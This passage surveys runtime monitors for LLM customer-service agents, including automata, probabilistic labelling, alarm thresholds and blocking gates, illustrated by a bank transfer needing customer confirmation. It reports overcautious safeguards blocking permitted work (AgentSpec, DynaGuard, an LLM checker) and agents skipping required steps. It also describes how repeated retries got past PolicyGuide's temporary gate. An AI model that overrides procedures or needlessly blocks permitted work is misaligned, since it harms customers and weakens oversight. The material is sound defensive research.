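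Alamdari and colleagues then tested judgement about order more directly, using lists of random observations such as a red oval next to a deer. These are trivial to label, so any mistakes come from reasoning about the sequence. A simple rule required one event to occur and another to follow at some later point. The models did well when the two events were adjacent. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy dropped close to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. The strongest models handled the simple rule at every distance but did worse on a more complex rule with 16 alternative sequences of events.

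The same pattern appeared when the researchers increased the number of rules from 1 to 20 and when they added irrelevant details to each step. Rewording the rules more precisely or adding the formula did not reliably help. They didn't test TRAC on these lists because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

The distance between events probably matters little for the bank's confirmation, which usually comes just before the transfer. It matters more for the identity check, which may come dozens of messages before it. The number of rules could be the bigger problem, because the airline policy has 43 requirements, more than twice as many as the largest set in this experiment. But the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

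A language model can also check a workflow well without a separate monitor, as one did in Cong and colleagues' office workflows once it had written down the state of each workflow. The case for a separate monitor is therefore strongest when sessions are long or policies have many rules. A monitor is still useful in shorter sessions because it always produces the same verdict from the same labels, so an auditor can trace a wrong verdict to either a label or a rule.

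Dividing the work this way also helps when a model writes the rules. Nikolaou and colleagues had four models write temporal formulas for 97 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's formulas were all valid in 96 tasks, but GPT-4.1 nano's were all valid in only 12, mostly because they referred to tools or facts that did not exist. When Haiku instead filled in fixed templates and ordinary software turned them into formulas, the formulas were valid for all 97 tasks. A valid formula can still fail to capture what the user asked for, and the list of required actions that Haiku extracted exactly matched the known solution in only 85 tasks.

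A language model can write the monitor's program before any customer arrives. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024), a language model translated written rules into temporal logic and then produced the program, checking its own output along the way. A bank could test such a program on sessions with known answers before using it, and the program would apply the rules the same way in every session.

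### From simulated tasks to conversations

None of TRAC's test environments involved a customer. An agent loading a truck performs a clearly described action at every step and never has to interpret a reply like "carry on with that then". The experiments therefore support using software to reason about the order of events, but they do not show how well a labeller would recognise consent.

TemporalGuard, which Itay Cohen and colleagues presented in 2026, is closer to the detector described here. According to Kekatos and colleagues, it treats a conversation with a language model as a trace, turns the messages into statements that are true or false, and checks them against safety rules about the past. The bank's confirmation rule is also about the past, so it fits this design well. Like TRAC, TemporalGuard relies on the step that turns messages into statements.

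*SpecGuard* claims to be the first to apply runtime verification to a language model's conversational behaviour, but TemporalGuard appears to do the same. *SpecGuard* is more persuasive in arguing that general dialogue safety has no ready-made specification, so designers must write rules that catch an attack spread over innocuous messages without penalising ordinary conversations about sensitive subjects. A bank has an easier task because it already has a written procedure for transfers.

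Another system, Agent-C, checks an agent's proposed actions against temporal rules while the model is still generating them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tests it on retail customer service and airline ticketing, which are much closer to the bank's situation than the truck and thermometer examples.

### Predicting a violation

TRAC also has a version that estimates the risk of an imminent violation. At each step, it generates several possible continuations of the agent's behaviour, labels them and applies the rules. The estimated risk is the share of continuations that contain a violation. If this exceeds a chosen threshold, TRAC intervenes, for example by reminding the agent of the rule.

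Alamdari and colleagues tested this version in the same three environments, with 40 runs per method and a three-step lookahead. The agents received the rules at every step but still broke some of them without TRAC. For every combination of model and environment, at least one type of intervention reduced the violation rate, and task performance did not fall significantly.

At the bank, the detector could make such an estimate after the customer says "Fine, carry on with that then". Suppose it generates five possible next actions for the agent, and three are transfer calls. All three would be violations because the request is in Verified, so the estimated risk is 60 percent. That could trigger the early reminder about the recipient and amount.

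Looking beyond the agent's next action is harder in a conversation. TRAC generates its continuations without any new input, which suits an agent working alone on a task. At the bank, the customer may reply between the agent's next action and the one after it, so the detector would have to generate her replies as well. If the generated replies were more agreeable than those of real customers, the detector would underestimate the risk of a transfer without a clear yes.

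## Uncertain labels and the decision to raise an alarm

The table lookup can give a wrong result if a label is wrong. Suppose the agent proposes the 900-pound transfer and the customer replies, "Fine, but what was the fee again?" If the labeller records a confirmation, the request moves to Confirmed and the transfer counts as "satisfied", although she never agreed to it. If she instead replies "go on then", meaning yes, and the labeller misses the confirmation, the request stays in Proposed and the detector reports a violation that did not happen.

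Early labelling mistakes do more damage because the automaton reads every later event from the wrong state. If the labeller misses a passed identity check, the request stays in General, where the automaton does not permit the agent to state the recipient and amount. The detector then reports two violations in a session that followed the workflow, one when the agent proposes the transfer and another when it sends the money. If the labeller records an identity check that never took place, the detector will not detect the missing check, even if every later label is correct.

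### A probability for each state

The labeller can give a probability for each possible event instead of choosing one, and the detector can then keep a probability for each state. Let b(s) be the probability that the request is in state s before a new message, and P(e | s) the probability that the message contains event e if the request is in that state. One possible event is "nothing relevant", which leaves the state unchanged. The new probability of state s′ is:

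b′(s′) = the sum of b(s) × P(e | s) over every s and e for which δ(s, e) = s′

If the table has a dash for s and e, the request stays in s, and b(s) × P(e | s) counts towards the probability of a violation.

In the original bank session, suppose the fee quote counts as a proposal with probability 0.4. If it does, "carry on with that then" counts as a yes with probability 0.5.

| After | Verified | Proposed | Confirmed |
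|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fee quote | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Carry on with that then" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The automaton permits the transfer only in Confirmed, so the transfer is a violation with probability 0.8.

A detector that rounded each label to yes or no would also flag this session, because 0.4 rounds to no. But if both probabilities were 0.6, both would round to yes and the verdict would be "satisfied", even though the probability that the customer confirmed would be only 0.36 and the transfer would more likely than not be a violation.

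The 0.5 applies only if the fee quote was a proposal, so the labeller has to estimate it on that assumption. A model that mislabels the quote as a proposal will probably also mislabel the reply as a yes, so treating the two errors as independent could be misleading.

The meaning of the 0.4 is also unclear, because more information might not settle whether the fee quote was a proposal. One sensible interpretation is the share of careful reviewers who would call the quote a proposal. A bank that requires an explicit yes could reasonably decide that a reply reviewers disagree about is not explicit, and set that reply's probability to zero.

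### Inferring states from usual behaviour

Runtime verification with state estimation, according to Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, adds probabilistic inference about hidden states to ordinary monitoring. A common tool for such inference is the hidden Markov model, which also uses the probability P(s′ | s) that a system in state s moves next to state s′. After each observation, it updates the probabilities as follows:

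b′(s′) is proportional to P(observation | s′) × the sum over s of P(s′ | s) × b(s)

The sum predicts the next state from past behaviour, and the first factor corrects that prediction using the new observation. This can help when a log has gaps. For example, if the message between a proposal and a transfer is missing, the model can estimate whether it accepted the proposal.

For the bank, this reliance on usual behaviour is also a danger. Suppose agents make a transfer at the next step 95 percent of the time when the customer has confirmed, and 1 percent of the time when she has not. The transfer call then becomes evidence of her consent, and the probability that she confirmed rises from 0.2 to:

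(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.96

The detector would approve the transfer because agents usually get transfers right. That may be accurate on average, but the detector is meant to catch the exceptions. It should therefore calculate the probability of a violation using only the conversation before the call as evidence.

### Aligning an uncertain trace

An auditor who aligns finished sessions with the procedure has the same problem with uncertain labels. *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs* (Bogdanov, Cohen and Gal, 2022) extends alignment to logs that give probabilities for events. The method combines the possible traces with the process model in one graph and searches it for the path with the lowest total penalty, where the penalties reflect each event's uncertainty.

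A simple cost for choosing a label with probability p is −ln p, which is zero for a certain label and rises as the label becomes less likely. If each missing step costs 1 and we treat the two labels as independent, the bank session has four readings:

| Fee quote is a proposal | "Carry on" is a yes | Cost of labels | Missing steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Yes | No | 1.61 | 1 | 2.61 |
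| No | Yes | 1.20 | 1 | 2.20 |
| No | No | 1.20 | 2 | 3.20 |

The reading with the lowest total penalty is that the agent followed the procedure, although its probability is only 0.2. Alignment favours readings that fit the procedure, so it tends to classify unclear sessions as compliant. The result also depends on the penalties. If the penalty for a missing step were only 0.1, the reading with a yes but no proposal would have the lowest total.

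Preferring readings that fit the workflow is useful for reconstructing a damaged log, which *Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events* (2022) calls trace recovery. But an auditor looking for skipped confirmations should also report the probability of a violation, which is 0.8 here.

### When to ask again

Whether the agent should ask the customer again depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an unnecessary question costs the bank 1 unit in lost patience and an unconfirmed transfer costs 100. Let p be the probability that the transfer would be a violation. If the agent asks, the expected cost is 1 − p, because the question is unnecessary only if the customer has already confirmed. If it does not ask, the expected cost is 100p. The agent should therefore ask when:

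100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101

This threshold is just under 1 percent, so the agent should certainly ask in the original session, where p is 0.8. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed violation.

With a 1 percent threshold, the agent would have to ask again even if the proposal and the yes were each 99.5 percent certain, because the probability of a violation would be 1 − 0.995² = 0.00998, slightly above 1/101. A confirmation button avoids this by removing most of the uncertainty. The bank can also set different costs for different transfers. If an unconfirmed transfer of 5 pounds costs only 2 units, the agent should ask when p exceeds 1/3.

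This calculation works only if the labeller's probabilities are accurate, and different language models can score on quite different scales. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compared two models that scored messages for signs of attack. With the same default thresholds, Gemma 4 12B detected 85 percent of attacks in the test half of the data and Qwen3 8B only 40 percent. Much of this gap came from the scale of the scores. The study used the other half of the data to choose new thresholds for each model, and Qwen3's were 40 percent lower. With these, Qwen3 detected 69 percent of attacks, while its false alarms rose only from 1.6 to 4.1 percent of benign messages.

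### When violations are rare

Suppose 10,000 sessions contain 10 violations, and the detector catches 95 percent of violations but also flags 2 percent of compliant sessions. On average, it raises 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms and about 0.02 × 9,990 = 200 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 22 is real. Catching every violation would raise the average number of true alarms only from 9.5 to 10. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1 percent of compliant sessions.

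Two hundred false alarms may still be acceptable if each one leads only to a question. With the costs above, the unnecessary questions cost 200 units and preventing 9.5 violations saves 950. But if a human reviews every alarm at 10 units each, the reviews cost about 2,090 units, more than twice what the violations would have cost.

The 2 percent here is a rate per session. If a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33 percent of compliant 20-message sessions. For plain prerequisites such as the bank's confirmation, the workflow check can wait until the agent proposes a write call, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

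### Setting the threshold from past sessions

The bank can also choose a threshold using past sessions that reviewers have judged. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called risk control. Its monitor receives a safety score at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. At the bank, the score could be 1 − p.

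A higher λ produces more false alarms, so the method looks for the highest one that keeps them within a chosen limit, ε. Suppose a threshold would have flagged k of n compliant past sessions. The method accepts it if:

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 corrects for the limited number of past sessions. With 499 compliant sessions and a limit of 2 percent, the threshold may flag at most 9 of them. With fewer than 49 sessions, even a threshold that flags none of them fails the test.

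The bank could instead limit the share of violations it misses by choosing the lowest threshold that meets the limit on past violations. To miss no more than 5 percent, it would need at least 19 known violations, and with exactly 19 it would have to set the threshold to catch them all. If 1 session in 1,000 contains a violation, reviewers would have to judge about 19,000 sessions to find that many.

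The limit holds on average over the sets of past sessions the bank might have used. A stricter version holds with a chosen level of confidence, but it sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more data. Both assume that new sessions resemble past ones, which may stop being true when the bank changes its agent or a fraudster finds a new approach.

Risk control also cannot improve a poor score. Schirmer and colleagues tested a monitor on multi-turn conversations written to provoke harmful answers, using Llama Guard's estimate of safety as the score. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the monitor detected fewer than 80 percent of the harmful conversations. On another dataset, with a score from a model trained for that task, it detected nearly all harmful outputs.

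### Scoring the whole conversation

Some detectors score how risky a conversation appears without modelling the workflow. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often. Its benchmark consists of eight-turn conversations, half harmful and half harmless but on similar topics.

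A weighted sum of the three signals did little better than chance. With its threshold set to catch 90 percent of harmful conversations, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. A small neural network that used these signals and several others flagged under 1 percent of harmless conversations, but 42.5 percent on a version of the benchmark with more varied wording. A variant trained to ignore differences between attack types flagged 17.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes on either version when it read the full transcripts, so the problem seems to be these detectors rather than the difficulty of judging whole conversations.

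After training on a larger benchmark with five types of attack, the network flagged 80 percent of ordinary chats and the variant flagged all of them. Mishra and colleagues then raised the thresholds so that each detector flagged at most 5 percent of 1,000 ordinary chats. At these thresholds, the network caught 64 percent of the benchmark's harmful conversations, while the variant caught all of them and flagged none of the ordinary chats.

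The variant's result may not hold on other chats, because the researchers measured its false alarms on the same chats they had used to set the threshold. Raising the threshold from only 0.476 to 0.492 changed the outcome from flagging every chat to flagging none, which suggests that a slight change in how customers talk could bring the false alarms back.

A detector can also rank conversations well but raise few useful alarms. When Mishra and colleagues tested the network on attacks written by people, it gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless chat 92 percent of the time. But it caught only 21 percent of the attacks with the threshold from the benchmark. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a similar gap in PrefixGuard, an earlier monitor for agents.

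Gosmar and Dahl tested a simpler check that looks for bursts of messages, repeated probing and messages of unusual length. In 100 synthetic conversations, it found 40 of 50 attacks and flagged 25 of 50 benign conversations. All 25 false alarms were conversations in which the user repeated a question for a legitimate reason. The researchers deliberately wrote half of the benign conversations this way, so the false alarm rate would probably be lower among ordinary customers, but many of them also repeat questions, such as asking about a fee twice. Adding keyword rules caught the remaining 10 attacks but left the same 25 false alarms.

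Detectors trained on malicious prompts have a similar problem with false alarms. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combines small classifiers that each specialise in a different collection of attacks. On single prompts from unfamiliar sources, the system flagged 31 percent of harmless prompts and missed 34 percent of malicious ones. It scored an F1 of 0.66 on multi-turn conversations.

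The workflow check and the risk score can catch different problems:

| Session | Workflow check | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends 900 pounds after "carry on with that then" | Violation | Probably no alarm, because the conversation is ordinary |
| A fraudster with stolen credentials confirms every detail | Satisfied | Possible alarm if the messages are unusual |
| A customer asks about the fee five times, then confirms | Satisfied | Possible false alarm |
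| A user gathers a neighbour's personal details through small questions | No alarm unless the policy has a rule for this | Possible alarm if the score tracks disclosures |

A bank could run both and raise an alarm whenever either one does, but it would get the false alarms from both. When Gosmar and Dahl added keyword rules to Gemma 4 in their main test of 1,000 messages, the combination found no more attacks and raised 27 more false alarms. When they added the rules and the behavioural check to Qwen3 at its default thresholds, the combination found 59 more attacks but also raised 47 more false alarms.

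They suggest treating the behavioural check as evidence for another component to consider, rather than as a verdict. Similarly, the bank could lower the threshold for asking the customer again when the risk score is high. It should not skip the workflow check when the score is low, because an unconfirmed transfer can happen in a calm conversation.

### Forecasting violations with a Markov chain

ProbGuard, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses past behaviour to estimate the chance of a future violation. It represents each moment as a state, which is a combination of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often each state leads to each other state in recorded runs and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

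For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard combines the chain with an automaton that tracks how much time remains. It then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

Suppose 70 percent of the bank's requests in Verified end without a transfer, 25 percent move to Proposed and 5 percent go straight to an unconfirmed transfer. Of the requests in Proposed, suppose 2 percent lead to an unconfirmed transfer and the rest end properly. The risk in Verified is then 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.055. This is above 1/101, so with the earlier costs it would be worth reminding the agent to state the details and ask for confirmation.

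The estimate is the same for a customer who has just passed the identity check and one who has just said "carry on with that then", because both requests are in the Verified state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the forecast can be wrong if the states omit relevant history. The bank could add a fact such as "the customer has given an unclear go-ahead", but each new fact can double the number of states. TRAC avoids this by generating continuations of the current session.

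The probabilities are also hard to learn when violations are rare. ProbGuard can add 1 to the count for every possible step so that it doesn't treat a step as impossible just because the recorded runs don't include it. Suppose 30 recorded requests pass through Verified, with the three possible next steps above, and none leads to an unconfirmed transfer. The estimated probability of that step is (0 + 1) / (30 + 3) = 3 percent. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the estimate is 30 times too high and would trigger a reminder for every verified customer. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario in their experiments, although their analysis requires at least 185 for a formal guarantee.

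ProbGuard was tested on simulated driving and household tasks, not conversations. It warned before the violation in all seven driving scenarios. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. Raising θ to 0.5 caused false alarms on 75 percent of safe drives, and raising it to 0.7 caused them on every safe drive.

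In the household tests without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6 percent of tasks and completed 59.4 percent. Stopping it whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6 percent, but completion fell to 10.4 percent. Warning the agent at the same threshold and letting it reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1 percent and completion to 47.7 percent. For a bank that still checks every transfer before it executes, a warning is the better use of a forecast, because the agent can still complete the many sessions in which no violation would have occurred.

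## When the check runs and what follows a violation

The timing of a verdict determines whether the bank can prevent a violation or only respond to it. A detector can run at four different moments:

| When the check runs | Effect on the unconfirmed transfer | Violations it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| After the session | Reports it when the money has gone | All of them |
| When the customer sends a message | Reminds the agent before it replies | Those later in the agent's turn |
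| Before each write call | Stops it | Those in messages and lookups |
| Before every agent action, including messages | Stops it | None, if the labels are right |

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which compiles each rule into an automaton that can check proposed tool calls live or audit recorded sessions. For safety properties the two uses agree, because every violation has a bad prefix, meaning an initial sequence of steps that no continuation can make compliant.

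### A violation without a write call

Suppose a customer of the telecoms company has no phone signal. The company's manual requires the agent to check the phone's status bar first, then airplane mode and the SIM card. The agent may tell her to reset the phone's network access settings only if they are wrong, but it tells her to reset them straight away. If her SIM card is locked, the reset can't help, and the manual requires the agent to escalate the problem.

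The agent broke the procedure with one message and made no write call, so a check that runs only before write calls would not have run. A check before a later call could report the missing diagnosis, but by then the customer would already have reset her phone.

### The coverage theorem

Kang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a verifier has to run. A partial sequence of events τ is valid if it can be continued into a complete sequence that the workflow G permits. A first deviation is a pair (τ, e), where τ is valid, e is the agent's next action, and τ followed by e is not valid. In the telecoms example, τ is the customer's complaint and e is the instruction to reset the settings. D(G) is the set of all first deviations that can arise in a session.

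A schedule S determines when the verifier runs. It covers a first deviation if the verifier runs after τ and before e takes effect, and C(S, G) is the set of first deviations it covers. The theorem assumes an ideal verifier, which permits an action exactly when the sequence stays valid. It also assumes that the verifier is binding, so a rejected action cannot take effect. Under these assumptions, the schedule keeps every session valid if and only if:

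C(S, G) = D(G)

In other words, the verifier must run before every first deviation that can arise.

The session is guaranteed to stay valid at every step if and only if the verifier runs at every first deviation, meaning an agent action that would make a valid sequence invalid. This is sufficient because the session starts as an empty sequence, which is valid, and customer messages and tool results cannot break the procedure. Only an agent action can, and the verifier rejects the first one that would. It is necessary because, if the schedule misses a first deviation, the agent can reach that point through valid steps, all of which the verifier permits, and then deviate without a check.

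The bank can use the theorem to decide whether checking write calls is enough. The bank's five-state automaton rules out two kinds of agent action while a request is open. One is making a transfer in any state except Confirmed, which a check on write calls covers. The other is sending a message that states the recipient and amount before the identity check. If the bank requires the identity check to come first, it has to check messages too. If it accepts either order, checking write calls covers every first deviation from the transfer rule.

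No real verifier is ideal, but the theorem is still useful because it separates wrong verdicts from missing checks. A better model can reduce wrong verdicts, but it cannot make up for a missing check.

### PolicyGuide's schedule and gate

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuide does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its verifier runs before the agent answers each customer message, and again after the system intercepts an unauthorised write call. If the agent looks up an account and then sends the customer an instruction, no check runs between those steps. The verifier can also misjudge a step, and its guidance on anything other than write calls is only advice.

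Even the block on write calls is temporary. After each customer message, the system removes the first unauthorised write call and runs the verifier again to tell the agent what is missing. It then blocks no more write calls until the customer's next message. At the bank, the transfer would go through if the agent ignored this guidance and repeated the call.

The researchers tested the gate at 13 saved points in airline sessions. It stopped the first unauthorised call every time. When they forced one retry at each point, all 13 retries went through, and when they forced ten, all 130 did. The gate closed again after each new customer message. Because the researchers scripted the retries, these tests show what the gate permits but not how often an agent would ignore the guidance.

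One recorded session shows how recovery is supposed to work. The system intercepted an agent's attempt to issue a compensation certificate, the verifier authorised it on the second check, and the agent's retry succeeded. A permanent gate, which stays closed until the verifier authorises the call, would also have let this retry through. Such a gate would be safer for the bank's transfers, and Kang and colleagues suggest it for deployments that need stricter control.

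### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

According to a summary by Basin and colleagues (2012), Schneider showed that security automata, which can only stop a program, can enforce only safety properties. The bank's transfer rule is a safety property, because a session that stops before an unconfirmed transfer has not broken the rule.

A monitor cannot enforce a duty, such as giving the telecoms company's reboot instruction, by stopping the session. If it stopped the session before the agent gave the instruction, the customer would never receive it.

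*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress an action without ending the program or insert actions of their own. They can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. At the telecoms company, an edit automaton could send the reboot instruction itself before the session closes. At the bank, it could hold back the transfer, use the call's arguments to ask "Send 900 pounds to the account ending 4471?", and release it after the customer says yes.

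A monitor can insert only actions that the company's side can perform, so it cannot answer for the customer or restart her phone. It also has to determine what to insert, which is easy for a standard confirmation question but harder for a diagnosis that depends on what she reports.

Another option is to make the duty strict enough that the monitor can enforce it by stopping other actions. In ContrAgent, a rule can require a particular tool call as the agent's next action after some trigger, and the monitor rejects anything else. When a duty has no deadline, ContrAgent reminds the agent of it at the end of the session. In a chat, that may be too late if the customer has already left.

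### Logging, reminding, asking and blocking

Logging a violation for a reviewer is the mildest response, and it suits a new detector whose false alarm rate the bank does not yet know. A reminder tells the agent which step is missing and lets the agent decide what to do next, as TRAC's interventions do. The detector can ask the customer directly if the agent might word the confirmation badly. The bank should also block the call for an unconfirmed transfer, because a reminder alone doesn't prevent the transfer.

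Without an explanation, an agent whose call is blocked may not know what to do next. ContrAgent returns the violated rule and, where it applies, the required next step, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund. It also removes the rejected call from the trace so that the monitor does not count the refund as issued. Each rule can specify a different response, such as redirecting the call to a safe alternative or escalating it to a person.

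*MENTOR* describes what can happen without such guidance. AgentSpec, a system that enforces written rules, blocked an agent's attempts to book business class in 13 of 20 runs of one task. The manual permitted an economy ticket, but AgentSpec did not suggest one, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. In another task, DynaGuard, a language model that judges tool calls, blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups. It required a user confirmation that the manual did not call for in that task.

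Xiao and colleagues measured how much different safeguards block on SOPBench, a benchmark with seven customer-service domains. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks per domain, some that the procedure permits and some that it forbids.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
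| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The agent with no safeguard never received the procedure, so its 32 percent is unsurprising. The comparison between the second language model and ContrAgent is more informative. Both blocked 98 percent of the forbidden tasks, but the language model also prevented most of the permitted ones. But SOPBench's procedures are given as explicit constraints, which suit an automaton. ContrAgent can test messages only by matching patterns, so at the bank it would have the same difficulty as a keyword list with "carry on with that then".

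Agents do not always retry after a block, even when it is clearly explained. With ContrAgent, completion of permitted tasks in the healthcare domain fell from 90 to 83 percent because the agent did not try again after receiving the block message. The bank should therefore set a limit on how often the detector can block the same request, after which the bank asks the customer directly or brings in a member of staff.

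### Withholding the tool

Concordat, Sikaroudi's library, makes most blocks unnecessary by limiting which tools the model can choose. Before each model turn, it gives the model only the tools for actions permitted in the current state. At the bank, an agent in the Verified state would have tools for looking up fees and payees, but would get the transfer tool only after the customer confirmed.

The model can still try to call a missing tool by name. Concordat returns an error before any of the tool's code runs and leaves the state unchanged. It permits only one tool call at a time, so each call starts from the state the previous one left. In Sikaroudi's first Haiku run with impatient customers, the model tried only once to make a write call before the customer said yes.

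When a tool is removed from the list, a model can treat that tool's earlier results as unreliable, as happened in the first live test. Sikaroudi then added a sentence to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and ended each tool result with the actions now available.

For steps that need a human decision, such as approving a refund, the model can only make the request. An approver supplied by the application has to grant or refuse it.

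Withholding tools does not control what the agent writes. An agent without the transfer tool can still tell the customer that the money is on its way, and the telecoms agent can give the wrong instruction without using a tool. Once the transfer tool is available, the agent can also call it with the wrong amount, so the bank still needs the guard on the tool's arguments.

### Constraining the choice of call

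*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the model is choosing it. One of its retail rules requires the agent to look up the customer by email before opening an order. The lookup must succeed and return the customer who owns that order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. If a solver finds that no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call before it executes. With an open-weight model, whose next-token probabilities are available, Agent-C goes back to the start of the tool name and generates another call. With a commercial model, it has to request a whole new response. If Agent-C still has no permitted call after a set number of attempts, it records an error that the model reads before its next attempt.

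The paper proves that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the session compliant. Its results on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, in percent, were:

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Tasks completed compliantly without it | Tasks completed compliantly with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 100 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

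Agent-C's perfect conformance follows from its design, as with the zero violations by Sikaroudi's gated agent. The gains in completed tasks are better evidence that the model usually finds a permitted alternative when Agent-C rejects its first choice.

Agent-C's traces contain only tool calls and data from the tools, so they do not include a customer's typed "yes". For the tests, the researchers added a tool called `action_confirmed`. If the agent decides when to call such a tool, the rule depends on how the agent reads the conversation, and an agent that takes "carry on with that then" for a yes would satisfy the rule.

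MENTOR, from October 2026, also suggests what the agent should do next. It translates a manual into temporal rules and treats the session as a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment determines their results. It uses this game to work out in advance which calls are unsafe, meaning they break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and which are progressing, meaning they bring the agent closer to completing an outstanding duty.

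In the paper's main example, a travel manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago first, MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests a distance check with both cities filled in. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is outstanding, up to a set number of calls.

For open-weight models, MENTOR can also change next-token probabilities. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token leads only to unsafe calls, and adds ηb if the token leads to a progressing call. In the experiments, η was 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and rises each time the agent makes a call that is not a progressing one.

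Suppose each tool name is one token, and the model gives the train booking a probability of 0.7, the distance check 0.1 and other safe calls 0.2. MENTOR changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which become 0, 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. If the agent makes a different call anyway, b rises to 2, and with the same starting probabilities the distance check would reach 0.85.

The researchers measured how often an agent completed a task in compliance with the manual in all five attempts. With MENTOR's advice as text, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 21 to 40 percent on retail tasks and from 34 to 61 percent on airline tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 23 to 26 percent on retail tasks and from 55 to 64 percent on airline tasks. Changing the token probabilities sometimes helped Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, when it had difficulty following the text. But on a separate set of banking tasks,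 the text alone raised Llama's score from 0 to 76 percent, while combining the text with probability changes raised it to only 43 percent.

These tasks involve no conversation with a customer. According to the paper, MENTOR cannot ensure that an agent's messages are correct and is therefore unsuitable for settings that require interacting with people. The bank could use MENTOR's method for suggesting the next tool call, but would need a separate labeller for confirmations and a check on what the agent writes.

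### Handing over to a person

Staff can resolve cases that the agent cannot, but a handover makes the customer wait, and the bank pays someone to do work the agent might have been able to finish. The telecoms policy permits a handover only when the agent cannot handle the request, and requires the agent to try its best first. The automaton should therefore treat a handover as an event with its own conditions.

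In 160 telecoms conversations with PolicyGuide, 18 ended with the task incomplete. In 10 of these, the verifier instructed the agent to hand the customer over although the policy still offered a fix. In the other 8, the agent said that a handover was necessary but did not make the call before the next check. The gate does, however, keep blocking handovers that the verifier has not authorised, and it stopped all 39 repeated attempts in the stress tests.

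Instructions may also help. With gpt-4.1 and Sikaroudi's added instruction about pushback, the gated agent handed over 7 of 50 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. The change of model may also have contributed.

When the bank hands a customer over to an employee, it should pass on the state of her request and the missing step. Otherwise the employee may repeat the identity check or assume that the customer has already confirmed the payment.

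### When the detector fails

The labeller may time out, or the verifier may return a reply the software cannot read. Either way, the detector can let the agent continue (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). PolicyGuide fails open. In all 13 stress-test cases where the second check crashed after an interception, the agent's retry went through.

Failing open keeps the service running but lets an attacker switch off the check by crashing the verifier. Failing closed prevents this, but an outage would then stop every customer's payments. The bank can let the agent answer questions about fees during an outage and hold transfers until the check works again or staff review them.

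### Recovering after a violation

If the agent sends a transfer without confirmation, the customer's later approval does not undo the violation, so the bank needs a separate procedure for completed violations. The agent could tell the customer what it sent and ask whether she wants to keep the payment. If she does not, it could pass the case to staff who can try to recall it. In the telecoms example, the violation stays on the record, but the agent can go back to the status bar and continue from there, so the customer can still get her signal back.

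### Cost and stored transcripts

PolicyGuide's verifier adds about 0.40 dollars per conversation to the cost of the agent. With GPT 5.4, the average was 0.34 dollars for the retailer, 0.40 for the airline and 0.56 for the telecoms company, where conversations are longer. The verifier runs about 7 to 11 times per conversation and writes more than 2,000 tokens each time, which accounts for roughly 70 percent of its cost. Conversations also take more than five times as long to complete with the verifier. A simulated retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35.

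At $0.40 each, 10,000 sessions cost $4,000. If 10 of them would contain a violation, as in the earlier example, the bank pays $400 per violation even if the verifier prevents all 10. This overstates the cost of prevention because PolicyGuide's guidance also helps agents complete tasks. A bank that only needs to prevent unconfirmed transfers could spend less by running the verifier only before write calls, since most sessions may never reach one.

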